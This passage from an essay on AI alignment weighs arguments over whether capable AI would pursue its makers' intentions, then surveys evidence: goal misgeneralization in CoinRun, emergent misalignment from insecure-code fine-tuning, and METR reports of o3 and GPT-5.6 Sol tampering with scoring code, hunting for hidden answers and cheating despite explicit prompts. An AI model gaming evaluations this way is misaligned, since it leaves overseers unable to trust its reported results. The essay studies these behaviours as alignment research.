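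Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* illustrates the point with a story he had come across in several versions but never traced to a source. Army researchers train a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it correctly sorts another 100 photographs. But in the Pentagon's own tests, it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky remarked in an email that a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake if trained on the same examples. If the researchers had wanted a weather detector, a network that detected tanks would have looked just as stupid.

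Counting shows why more computing power doesn't help. If pictures have only two pixels, each black or white, there are four possible pictures and 2⁴ = 16 ways to sort them into "yes" and "no". After a teacher labels three pictures, two of the sixteen ways still fit, and they differ on the fourth. Each new label halves the number of ways that remain. But a black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures, and no teacher will ever label more than a minute fraction of them. The learning algorithm's biases determine how it sorts the rest, which may not be how the teacher would sort them.

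This answers the charge of contradiction, but part of Hibbard's objection remains. A superintelligence that had read what people have written about happiness would have far more information than some labelled photographs provide, and could predict quite reliably how Hibbard would classify a smiley. So a lack of information can't be the whole problem. The problem must be that the old recogniser, rather than the machine's later knowledge, still determines what the machine is rewarded for.

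Yudkowsky's essay also describes a case in which the machine misclassifies nothing. Suppose its concept of a smile is exactly Hibbard's. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to behave well. Once it has powerful technology of its own, it can wire people's faces into a permanent smile. The problem is that its makers rewarded the wrong thing, even though the machine understands smiles perfectly.

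Hibbard had changed his design by then. In his 2004 version, one set of learning processes would keep updating the machine's definition of human happiness, using people's agreement as the reward, and a second set would learn behaviour that made people happy by that definition. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. He said the new machine might prefer tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" to the agreement of actual people. He seems to dismiss the change too quickly, since people can at least correct a definition that keeps learning from them, provided the machine doesn't interfere with their agreement.

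Hibbard thought that even the hard-wired machine might come to understand what would really make people happy, and modify itself accordingly. Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard was imagining himself in the machine's place and predicting what he would do.

### Loosemore's contradiction

Loosemore turned that hope into an argument. Like Hibbard, he begins with two descriptions that he thinks can't fit the same machine: it is so intelligent that nobody can stop it, and it believes that benevolence might involve violently forcing something on people. Loosemore points out that we would question the sanity of a person who proposed to make humanity happy by rewiring everyone's brain and keeping them all in bottles.

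Loosemore then considers an obvious safeguard, code that checks the AI's plans against what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called something like this an extremely good idea, but he worried that an AI told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without consulting them first. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version from 2015, he adds that Yudkowsky had tacitly ranked efficiency above every other instruction, when an engineer could just as easily rank it near the bottom. This is a fair objection to Yudkowsky's example, though it depends on the engineer getting the order right.

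Loosemore accused his opponents of taking for granted an architecture he called Canonical Logical AI. Its knowledge consists of symbols with clear meanings, which logical machinery combines into statements about the world, and its goal is one more such statement. In his alternative, Swarm Relaxation Intelligence, knowledge is spread over many simple elements, few of which mean anything alone. These elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many of the weak constraints between them as possible, and the same process produces both the system's thoughts and its motives. The dopamine drip would satisfy one constraint about pleasure but violate thousands of others about things like consent, work and friendship, so the system would never settle on it.

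He says that nobody has built a general intelligence of the logical kind, while there are about seven billion of the other kind, namely people. The comparison helps him less than he thinks, because in a system of weak constraints, the others can outweigh any one constraint. People take a great deal of context into account, and intelligent people have still favoured such things as compulsory sterilisation.

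The paper centres on the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, Loosemore's name for an assumption he finds in his opponents' stories. An AI that follows the doctrine can't consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong once it has reached a conclusion, whatever the evidence. Yet a superintelligence would know that its abstract concepts have vague edges, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it has to cut its searches short, sometimes at a point that affects the answer. It would also know that design faults happen, and its programmers would be telling it that the drip was one. So a superintelligence that followed the doctrine would believe that it is fallible but act as if it weren't. In the 2015 version, Loosemore calls this the heart of his argument and uses it to support premise 2. If the AI ignores such a glaring inconsistency over the drip, he argues, there is no reason to think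 that it did so only once. It probably behaved this way throughout its childhood, in which case it could never have become superintelligent.

Finally, he predicts that a logical AI that discovered the contradiction would want to get rid of it, and that the best way would be to turn itself into a Swarm Relaxation system, with the checking code stored as securely as possible. It would do this to become more stable, even if it had no concern for human values. He concludes that even the worst-designed AI would end up safe.

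Whether there is a contradiction depends on what the AI is supposed to be wrong about. Let U be the target its designers wrote down, say the amount of dopamine in people's brains, and let M be what they meant. One machine picks the action with the highest expected U. Another picks the action with the highest expected M and treats U as evidence about M. Suppose the drip scores 100 on U and ordinary care scores 60. Both machines assign a 99 per cent probability to the designers having made a mistake, in which case the drip scores −1,000 on M and ordinary care scores 50. Otherwise, M is the same as U. For the second machine, the drip has an expected score of −989 and ordinary care about 50, so it provides ordinary care. The first machine compares only the U scores and installs the drip. It can do this without having any false beliefs, even after taking people's protests into account and concluding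 that its designers almost certainly made a mistake.

Loosemore's contradiction would arise in the second machine if it went ahead with the drip anyway. It doesn't arise in the first, which isn't treating its reasoning as infallible and would drop the plan at once if someone showed it that drips don't raise dopamine.

The argument from childhood has the same gap. A machine that ignores evidence about steel will build bridges that fall down, so it will have to improve or stay incompetent. But a machine with an unintended target can build excellent bridges, because the target doesn't make its predictions wrong. Its designers may notice the target and correct it while the machine is young. That would be good engineering, as in the practical version, but the machine's competence doesn't guarantee that it will happen. As for self-repair, the dopamine machine has no contradiction to fix, and it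 would judge any proposed redesign by how much dopamine would result.

Another critic in the same debates argued from ordinary software. Companies want products that understand what customers expect of them, and each generation does this somewhat better. To become an existential danger, software would have to get catastrophically worse at understanding what people mean while getting vastly better at doing things they didn't mean. The critic expected that a robot that had to attend a class and pass a test might step on a student's toes and need fixing, but wouldn't take over the world in order to pass.

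This has held up very well as a forecast about understanding. But it is an argument from a trend, so it can support only the practical version. It also gives no reason to think that a machine that understands its instructions will care about them, and MIRI's side thought that making it care was the hard part.

### The genie that knows

Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave the best-known reply to Loosemore, with the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care. In his opening parody, a man asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values and finds himself in a heap of ashes. He reasons that a superintelligence couldn't have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to do as he asked, and that nobody had made it hateful, so the disaster was impossible. He overlooks the possibility of a genie that isn't stupid, weak or hostile, but has no interest in what he really meant.

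An intelligent genie will understand the man's values, perhaps in more detail than he could describe them, but its own aims may have nothing to do with them. Bensinger said that an unfriendly superintelligence could even work out that its programmers would regret how they had written it if they knew what it was doing, but would carry on anyway.

An obvious response is to build the AI to do what we mean and let it work out what that is. Bensinger considered this at length. Programmers could spell out human preferences themselves, or write a program that works them out and satisfies them. Under this third approach, they would instead solve the general problem of meaning, make the AI obey the real meaning of its instructions, and tell it in English to satisfy their preferences.

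He doubted that the third way was any easier. Understanding meaning might involve thousands of separate problems with no common solution. Interpreting the word "friendly" correctly might already require a good theory of what people value. Even an AI that understood a command might choose a dreadful way to carry it out unless it also cared about what the speaker had left unsaid.

Bensinger's main objection is that a superintelligence's understanding of human values would come too late to help its programmers. He distinguishes the first program that people write, the "seed", from the superintelligence it later turns itself into. The superintelligence would be able to say how to build a friendly AI, but the programmers need that advice before they write the seed. They could tell the seed to abandon its first values and become friendly as soon as it is clever enough. But that instruction also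 has to be in code, with some test for what counts as friendly, and the programmers have to write the test with the understanding they have at the time. In a passage quoted by Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Bensinger says the programmers' imperfect grasp of value "remains the causal basis of the fully-grown superintelligence's actions".

The programmers might find a way to make the seed care about their true intentions, so that each improvement brings it closer to those intentions. Bensinger answered that they would then have solved the problem of friendly AI, which wouldn't show that the problem had never existed.

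I think this defeats the strong version, at least for machines of the kind it describes, because it gives a consistent account of a very capable system that doesn't pursue what its makers intended. It is a weaker objection to the general claim that safety is part of building AI that works. A defender can agree that getting an AI to care is hard and still say that engineers will have to do it to get a useful product. The possibility of an uncaring genie also doesn't make one likely. Bensinger expected capability to come first for separate reasons, which concern how research proceeds rather than concepts.

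### What each side needs

Loosemore didn't accept that he had missed an option. A commenter on the 2015 essay described an AI that maximizes a predicate called B001, its programmers' faulty definition of benevolence. The AI may realise that people would prefer B002, the commenter wrote, but it has no reason to switch. Loosemore answered that this merely repeated the standard story, and that his paper had examined exactly this mismatch between the programmed definition and the ordinary one. Another commenter accused him of equivocating when he says the AI "believes" that benevolence involves violence. If "benevolence" means what the code defines it to mean, the belief may be true. If it means ordinary benevolence, nothing in the story shows that the AI believes this. Loosemore dismissed the objection as pedantry, but it rests on the same distinction as the one between U and M, and his argument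 needs an answer to it.

Critics also said that Loosemore had defined "superintelligence" as something too clever to install the drip, which ruled out any counterexample. He replied that the charge fails if there are substantive grounds for distinguishing two kinds of system. He did have grounds, since a system that weighs all its knowledge at once differs from one that hands a fixed sentence to a planner. But the difference concerns how a system reaches its conclusions, and either kind could have aims its makers didn't choose.

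His strongest example, from the discussion of his paper, is a plan that fails by the AI's own standard. A gardening AI has to pick strawberries for the kitchen, and its planner keeps choosing a flamethrower. The AI knows that the strawberries will arrive as charcoal, and the people in the kitchen are shouting at it. A machine that goes ahead really is stupid, and it probably won't conquer anything. But the flamethrower plan fails at the AI's goal of delivering strawberries, whereas the dopamine drip does deliver dopamine.

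In an exchange headed *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, one participant says that an AI doesn't expect its goal statement to be fallible. The other asks which AI, and complains that people keep treating a fact about one architecture as true of every AI. The first replies that the claim means only that programs execute their code. Both are partly right, because every program runs its code, but that code may include instructions to revise the program's goals based on what it learns.

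Bensinger's side can refute the strong version with just one possible design whose knowledge grows while its goals stay fixed. To predict a disaster, it must also show that people are likely to build such a system without noticing. Loosemore must show that every route to high capability passes through a design that revises its goals, and that the revisions lead towards what the makers intended. His paper gives little reason to expect the revisions to go that way. Requiring consistency removes goals that conflict with one another or with the facts, but it doesn't favour the makers' goals over other consistent ones. A system free to rewrite its goals many times might drift far from the ones it started with.

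When asked about an AI whose builders hadn't bothered to give it empathy, Loosemore said the case was outside the discussion and compared it to designing a bridge without trying to use materials that could hold a person's weight. The comparison treats empathy as something designers have to put in. If so, empathy doesn't come automatically with intelligence, and Loosemore is defending the practical version, though he doesn't seem to have noticed.

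### Any goal with any intelligence

The general principle behind Bensinger's genie is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. According to the thesis, almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paper clips as possible.

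Yudkowsky once challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which part of the case for risk he denied. Yudkowsky's wording of the thesis included several claims: intelligence can serve any compact goal, reasoning about means works for any chosen end, AIs aren't automatically nice, and moral internalism is false. Moral internalism is the view that anyone who truly sees that an act is right will feel some motivation to do it. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs aren't automatically nice. He found the other statements too full of jargon to be sure about, but assumed they meant roughly the same thing.

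Someone can accept internalism, the view that goodness motivates everyone who understands it, and still expect an AI to be dangerous because it never comes to understand goodness. And if internalism were true, a brilliant AI might become moral without becoming obedient, and might even conclude that its makers' plans were wrong. So moral philosophy supports premise 2 less than one might hope, because the premise is about what the makers intend, which may not be what is right.

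The thesis is also only about what is possible in principle, which both sides tend to forget. If it is true, the strong version is false, since a capable AI could have a goal its makers never intended. But the practical version claims only that the usual ways of building AI give it suitable goals, which could be true even if many other kinds of mind are possible. Similarly, dogs could in principle be almost any size, but people who breed dachshunds can expect small dogs.

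The Quanta Magazine column argues that the thesis doesn't describe real intelligence. It says human intelligence is tied to goals, values, a sense of self and a particular culture, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests a pure intelligence could exist without them. On this view, a generally intelligent AI would probably have to develop its goals through a social upbringing of its own, and engineers couldn't easily insert them.

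That may well be right, but it doesn't support premise 2. If goals develop through upbringing and are hard to insert directly, makers have less control over them than Bostrom supposed. Children share their parents' culture and have much the same biology, yet they regularly want things their parents didn't intend. The objection does cast doubt on the idea of a machine that combines superhuman planning with a single mechanical wish. An AI whose goals had developed together with its understanding would probably want many things, possibly including human company or approval.

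The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a different objection, that the argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control relies on general intelligence of the kind humans have, while the claim that it could have any goal at all relies on a narrower sense, skill at finding means to a given end. An agent with only that skill might pursue paper clips forever, but one with general intelligence could presumably also ask whether paper clips were worth pursuing. If each claim is true only in its own sense of "intelligence", the two together don't support the conclusion.

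Loosemore similarly objected to researchers who replaced the everyday meaning of intelligence with a formal one, under which a relentless optimiser counts as intelligent by definition. He thought any definition had to first cover what human beings already do.

One can meet this objection by dropping the word, because premise 1 requires only capability, and a capable system can have a goal its makers didn't choose. That leaves the factual question of whether a system could become capable enough to overpower humanity without also becoming able to reflect on its goals. Perhaps it couldn't, since outwitting people over months or years takes flexible thinking, which includes noticing when a project has stopped making sense.

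But the ability to question a goal doesn't determine what will replace it. Reflection has to start from something the agent already cares about. MIRI's technical agenda, in a passage Barnett quotes, points out that people who learn why natural selection made sex pleasurable don't turn against contraceptives. Similarly, there is no obvious reason why reflection should bring an AI closer to its developers' purposes.

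### What language models changed

Bensinger's argument about timing assumed that a machine would come to understand people only after it was too powerful to correct. Language models have reversed that order. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could discuss an ethical problem sensibly and usually followed the intention behind an instruction, but was nowhere near able to take over the world. Many people thought this refuted MIRI. MIRI's defenders replied that they had never doubted that AI would understand human values, only that it would care about them.

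In his 2023 post, Barnett agrees that MIRI never expected AI to remain ignorant of human values. His claim is about a different problem, which MIRI called value identification. Solving it means producing an explicit function that takes a description of an outcome and rates how good it is, roughly as people would judge it. An AI that understands human values might still be no use for this, because it might lie or stay silent, while the function has to give answers that its makers can read.

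Barnett thinks GPT-4 was well on the way to being such a function. Users can describe an outcome to it, ask whether the outcome is good, and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He expected later models to do this for images and other material too. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about the answers.

He collects much evidence that MIRI expected this part to be hard. Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, wrote in a 2016 paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a talk the next year, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called it a fairly realistic picture of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. In 2010, Yudkowsky warmly approved a remark that controlling Earth's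 destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to be as good with language as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

A person can fail to do what a speaker wants because the instruction doesn't capture it, or because the person doesn't want to obey. According to Barnett, MIRI used to think both problems would be hard to solve for AI, and the first has turned out to be easier. He thinks the old point about the complexity of human values shows only that an AI has to learn them, since nobody could write them all down.

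He also corrects a common reading of Bensinger's slogan, in which the genie disobeys its instructions. On his reading, the genie carries out its programmed objective only too exactly and doesn't care about the intention behind it. A better statement of the objective would therefore have helped a great deal, and language models make one much easier to get.

Barnett's opponents can still appeal to the second problem. Soares has said that most of alignment is directing a powerful mind at any target at all, rather than choosing the target. Some people who replied to the post defended this by contrasting beliefs with preferences. They argued that false beliefs make an AI fail, so they get corrected. Unintended preferences don't get corrected in the same way, so an AI can learn about human values without changing its own preferences.

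Other replies raised a doubt about the function itself, the same one Carlsmith illustrated with the search for the most catlike image. Suppose one option in 100,000 is terrible but the judge mistakenly gives it top marks. A system that considers ten options will meet such an option about once in 10,000 tries. With the same judge, a system that considers a million options has a more than 99.99 per cent chance of meeting at least one (1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000), and it will choose it.

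Barnett anticipates part of this. He thinks it is unreasonable to demand moral judgement much better than a human's, and inconsistent with what MIRI's writers had asked for. In an early essay, Yudkowsky imagined a wish to get one's mother out of a burning building, which a literal-minded genie might grant by throwing her out. Yudkowsky presents the problem as conveying all the judgements that the wisher would make, and Barnett says these are ordinary human judgements, already in the wisher's head. That is a persuasive reading of the essay, but it doesn't settle whether such judgements are enough under a very strong search. The answer probably depends on whether developers use the model to choose among plans that other systems have proposed or to define a target for all-out maximization.

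Barnett's evidence considerably strengthens the practical version. It removes one old reason for thinking safety a separate and nearly impossible task, because the common sense that makes an assistant useful can also help its developers specify what they want. It also weakens the seed argument, because developers can have a model that isn't yet dangerous judge the next one's behaviour instead of having to write a test for friendliness without help.

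The strong version lacks that support. Barnett distinguishes being able to report human values from wanting to promote them, so he and his opponents agree that a system could do one without the other. Experiments in which trained models recognise what a user wants but do something else are evidence about how often this happens.

### Machines that are too dumb

The remaining premise is premise 1, that an AI has to be competent to endanger humanity. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, disputes it more strongly than most. He argues that the real threat comes from machines that are too dumb, and his examples are systems that beat everyone at one thing but could do nothing else. Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion but couldn't move the pieces on a board, and the self-driving car that won a 2007 competition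 couldn't play chess. He says people who see such a performance assume the machine is clever in other ways and trust it where it is incompetent. For example, a diagnostic program might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it doesn't cover.

Bundy thinks that errors like these threaten individuals but not humanity. He wants AI systems to carry a model of their own limits and to warn users who are about to exceed them. He admits one large exception: a dumb machine could threaten humanity if people were stupid enough to let it unleash weapons of mass destruction on its own. In 1983 Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, in which satellites would detect a Soviet missile launch and lasers would destroy the missiles from space. The system would have had only seconds to act, so no human could have checked its decision. Bundy was among the computer scientists who argued that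 it would most likely respond to a false alarm and start the war it was meant to prevent. Earlier warning systems had reacted to a moonrise and a flock of geese, but people were there to call off the response.

The proposal would have been a real case of the known exception to premise 1, a blundering system connected to weapons. A defender of the reduction can call such a case bad engineering, with some justification, since a system that mistakes geese for warheads doesn't do what its makers want. But then the first half of the original dilemma has to be qualified to say that an AI that botches its task is harmless only if nobody has connected it to anything that can kill on a large scale.

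Bundy's forecast has aged less well than his warning. He expected AI to remain a collection of narrow systems coordinated by people, but a single language model now handles a range of tasks that he would have given to many separate programs. His account of intelligence has lasted better. He argues that there are many kinds of intelligence rather than one scale for ranking animals and machines, and that a machine can be far ahead of people in one kind and hopeless in another. He expects the hopeless areas to shrink but never disappear.

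Bundy shares Hibbard and Loosemore's low opinion of the doomsday stories, but his account is a problem for their argument. Both infer that a machine that is stupid about one thing would be stupid about everything. Hibbard argues that a machine that misjudges a smile couldn't run a galaxy, and Loosemore that a machine that sees nothing wrong with the drip could never have become superintelligent. If competence is as uneven as Bundy says, a machine could be superb at engineering and strategy and still have a poor grasp of what people want. A dangerous machine could then make even the crude misunderstanding that MIRI's writers disowned, although the progress of language models has made this one of the less likely ways for things to go wrong.

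## Do capability and motivation come apart in trained systems?

A machine could know what people want without caring about it, but Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argued that this possibility tells us little about the machines people are likely to build. He distinguished the orthogonality thesis, which concerns what kinds of mind could exist, from an engineering claim he called the process orthogonality thesis, which holds that giving a system its capabilities and giving it its goals are independent processes. The old warnings depend on something like this second claim. If engineers can finish the capabilities first, a very capable machine may have the wrong goals for a time, but this may never happen if a single process produces both.

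This is the best modern case for premise 2. Garfinkel's examples of systems that don't fit the process thesis were a thermostat, the chess computer Deep Blue, the human brain and OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. OpenAI Five began by acting more or less at random, and reinforcement learning improved it by rewarding events that tend to lead to wins. Each adjustment that made it better at fighting also made it more inclined to pursue what a winning team pursues, so it never had the skill without the aim.

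Some of the examples are easier to dispute. Deep Blue got much of its strength from fast hardware and a search through possible moves, while a separate evaluation function scored the positions. If its engineers had reversed the signs in that function, Deep Blue would have searched just as deeply for ways to lose. People with similar abilities can also care about very different things, and a psychopath may be as good as anyone at getting what he wants. The same learning algorithm can train one network to play Dota and another to control a robot hand, but this does little to weaken Garfinkel's argument, because each trained network is still tied to the task it was trained on.

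Suppose a company wants a robot that tidies houses. A robot that has learned only to reduce the amount of stuff on the floor will throw away the children's homework, and the company will find this out at the first trial. Until the company can teach the robot what people mean by "tidy", it has no product, nor has it built a robot that is excellent at tidying but has a terrible goal. On this view, bad motivation mostly shows up as poor performance, long before the robot is capable enough to be dangerous.

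In language models, ability and intended motivation probably stay together best when training copies people, and separate most easily when it rewards scores. A model that learns to write letters of complaint by predicting real ones is learning from letters that somebody thought worth sending, so it picks up some of what people approve of along with the skill. Reinforcement learning on results weakens that link, because when an automatic check scores the outcome, the model can find methods that no person has ever used or approved.

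### The coin at the end of the level

A trained AI can fail in unfamiliar conditions because it loses its skill, or because it stays competent but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Only the second kind of failure counts against Garfinkel's view. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and called it goal misgeneralization.

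Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a program generates each new level. A character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall, and the agent became good at getting there. The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

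The reward was correct throughout, since the agent never earned anything for running to the right in itself. But in training, running to the right and going for the coin led to the same place, so both earned the same reward, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn.

It takes some care to say that a small neural network has a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its behaviour: that it is an agent pursuing some reward, or that it is a mere "device" following a fixed pattern. If the first explanation makes the observed path more probable, and the agent still earns little of the intended reward, they count the case as goal misgeneralization. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each goal the agent might have. Suppose "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" start out equally likely. If a path that skips the coin has a probability of 0.001 under the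 first goal and 0.2 under the second, the probability that the agent is after the right-hand end becomes 0.2 / 0.201, or about 99.5 per cent. (These figures are invented. The researchers could carry out the full calculation only in a very small grid world, because it is intractable for a real network.)

A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the training on 100,000 generated levels and found that the agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. A simple baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent, because a character that pays no attention to the coin will still often bump into it. The paper attributes the 3.63-point difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, which is plausible. When the trained agent missed the coin, it kept moving right past it.

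Langosco and colleagues produced the same effect in other ways. They trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and when they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They trained another to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. In a third game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training but plentiful in the test, and the agent gathered all of them before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless.

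These experiments show that a trained system can be skilful without having learned the intended goal. They also give Garfinkel some support. The agents learned goals that had gone with success throughout their training, not arbitrary ones such as making paper clips, and a little more variety in the training removed most of the problem. In CoinRun, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin when 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level.

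But the people who added those levels already knew what the agent had confused with the coin. The agent also knew nothing outside its game, including that people care about coins, so CoinRun can't show what happens when a system understands what its makers want.

### Insecure code and lists of numbers

Large language models do have that understanding. Betley and colleagues (2025) took models that developers had already trained to behave well and fine-tuned them on a narrow task. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their study, describes the training examples as conversations in which an assistant supplied computer code containing security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise alarming answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model specialised in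 programming.

Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the conversation presented as educational, as if for a class on security. The second result matters more for premise 2, because these models practised writing much the same faulty code as the models that did change, and so much the same skill. Their wider behaviour differed because the assistant was doing what the user wanted in the educational examples and quietly harming the user in the others.

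This result partly supports Garfinkel's view. A single round of training changed both what the models could do and how they behaved, so the two were hardly independent. But nobody had asked for the resulting behaviour. If one process produces both skills and motives, changing the training data to affect one may also alter the other in a way the developer didn't foresee.

A related experiment changed a model's motives while teaching it almost no skill. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same insecure code and had the resulting "teacher" generate sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 or 187 (the section of the California penal code on murder). Training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, even though they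 taught no obvious skill and a person inspecting them would find nothing wrong.

Both experiments are artificial, since the researchers deliberately trained on bad data. They show that conduct can change while skill stays roughly the same, but they don't show that this happens when developers are trying to build a good product.

### What o3 answered

The evidence from ordinary development comes mainly from reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the intended task. The nonprofit METR tests how much AI models can do on their own, largely with programming and AI research tasks. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several models that cheated on these tasks and focuses on o3, which OpenAI released that year.

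In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation on a graphics processor. The scoring code worked out the correct answer itself, ran o3's program, timed it and compared the results. o3's program searched the scoring code's memory for that answer, switched off the mechanism that made the timing accurate, and returned the answer, so it seemed to do the calculation almost instantly. In another case, o3 redefined the test for equality so that any answer would count as equal to the right one.

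This is a real-life version of the assistant that rewrote the company's tests. o3's behavior is hard to explain as incompetence, because the model had to work out how the scoring worked and interfere with it without causing an error. When METR later asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics program matched what the user intended, it answered "no" every time.

An earlier system, trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, learned to collect points instead of finishing the race. It had no idea what a race was, so it couldn't have known that it was doing anything wrong. Hibbard and Loosemore expected this kind of fault to disappear as machines came to understand people, but o3 cheated even though it had that understanding.

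This reading is uncertain for two reasons. On some other tasks, o3 reliably replied that its cheating had been what the user wanted, so misunderstanding may explain some of the cases. And a model's answer to a pointed question afterwards is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour. METR had some better evidence from the reasoning that models like o3 write out before they act. OpenAI ran METR's automatic classifier over this reasoning for 2,752 of METR's past queries, then gave METR the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 chosen at random. In the flagged cases, METR found reasoning about the cheat that was much like what the model had written in its answers.

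How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR detected cheating in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of research engineering tasks, it was more than 43 times as common, at roughly 30 per cent of runs, and on one task o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that this may be because models could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to get round and perhaps gave them the idea. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder. METR thinks it may have missed many cases, since each of its two detection methods caught some cheats that the other missed.

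Clearer instructions had almost no effect on how often o3 planned to cheat. METR tested different sentences in the prompt for one RE-Bench task, running each version 20 times. The model still planned to cheat in most runs when told to solve the problem in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. The people METR paid to attempt the same tasks had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who cheated in this way, though people could also cheat more simply by starting the clock late.

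The most likely explanation, which METR gives, is that cheating had earned reward in training, where models practise on similar tasks, and that o3 kept cheating in METR's tests even though it received no reward there. This doesn't require o3 to have had a secret ambition. Garfinkel is right that one process produced both the skill and the inclination, but that process responded to scores, so the developers' intentions influenced it only as far as the scores expressed them. Training of this kind can tie a model's motivation closely to whatever earns reward and still leave that motivation different from what anyone intended.

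### Three time horizons for one model

A year later, cheating had become common enough to make measurements of capability unreliable. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's "50% time horizon".

METR arrives at this number by first finding out how long each task takes a skilled person. It then gives the tasks to the model and looks for the length at which the model succeeds half the time. As eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, the horizon is about human working time and doesn't measure how long the model runs. A model with a horizon of two hours can do about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, and it may do them in ten minutes. In a simplified form, the probability of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

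*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* says how steeply success falls off with length and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR set Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anything from a few minutes to an entire day.

METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task forbids. It detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software set-up. In some runs, Sol submitted intermediate answers containing code that revealed information about hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depends on how these runs are counted.

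| How METR treats cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

An invented example shows how the same runs can yield such different answers. A model attempts tasks of 4, 8 and 16 hours, ten times each, and fails twice at every length. The other eight runs are all honest successes at 4 hours. At 8 hours, five are honest and three are cheating, and at 16 hours, two are honest and six are cheating. If cheating counts as failure, the success rates are 80, 50 and 20 per cent, and the horizon is 8 hours. If the cheating runs are excluded, the rates are 80, 71 and 50 per cent, and the horizon is 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80 per cent at every length. Because it never falls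 to 50 per cent, the horizon is somewhere beyond 16 hours, and any figure for it would be a guess.

METR doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. All of them depend on how much of the cheating it detected. The 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks to measure anything. Throwing out the cheating runs left no data at all for several long tasks that would have been informative, which is why the upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, amounts to more than five years of full-time work. Even the conventional figure could be 5 hours or 40. To judge what Sol could do, METR relied on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says that it didn't change its conclusions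 as a result.)

The three treatments also measure different things. Counting cheats as failures estimates how much honest work a customer can expect from the model, but it understates capability if Sol cheated on tasks it could have done properly. Counting them as successes measures how well Sol can score by any means. This overstates capability, because finding a hole in a test may be far easier than doing the week's work the test was meant to check.

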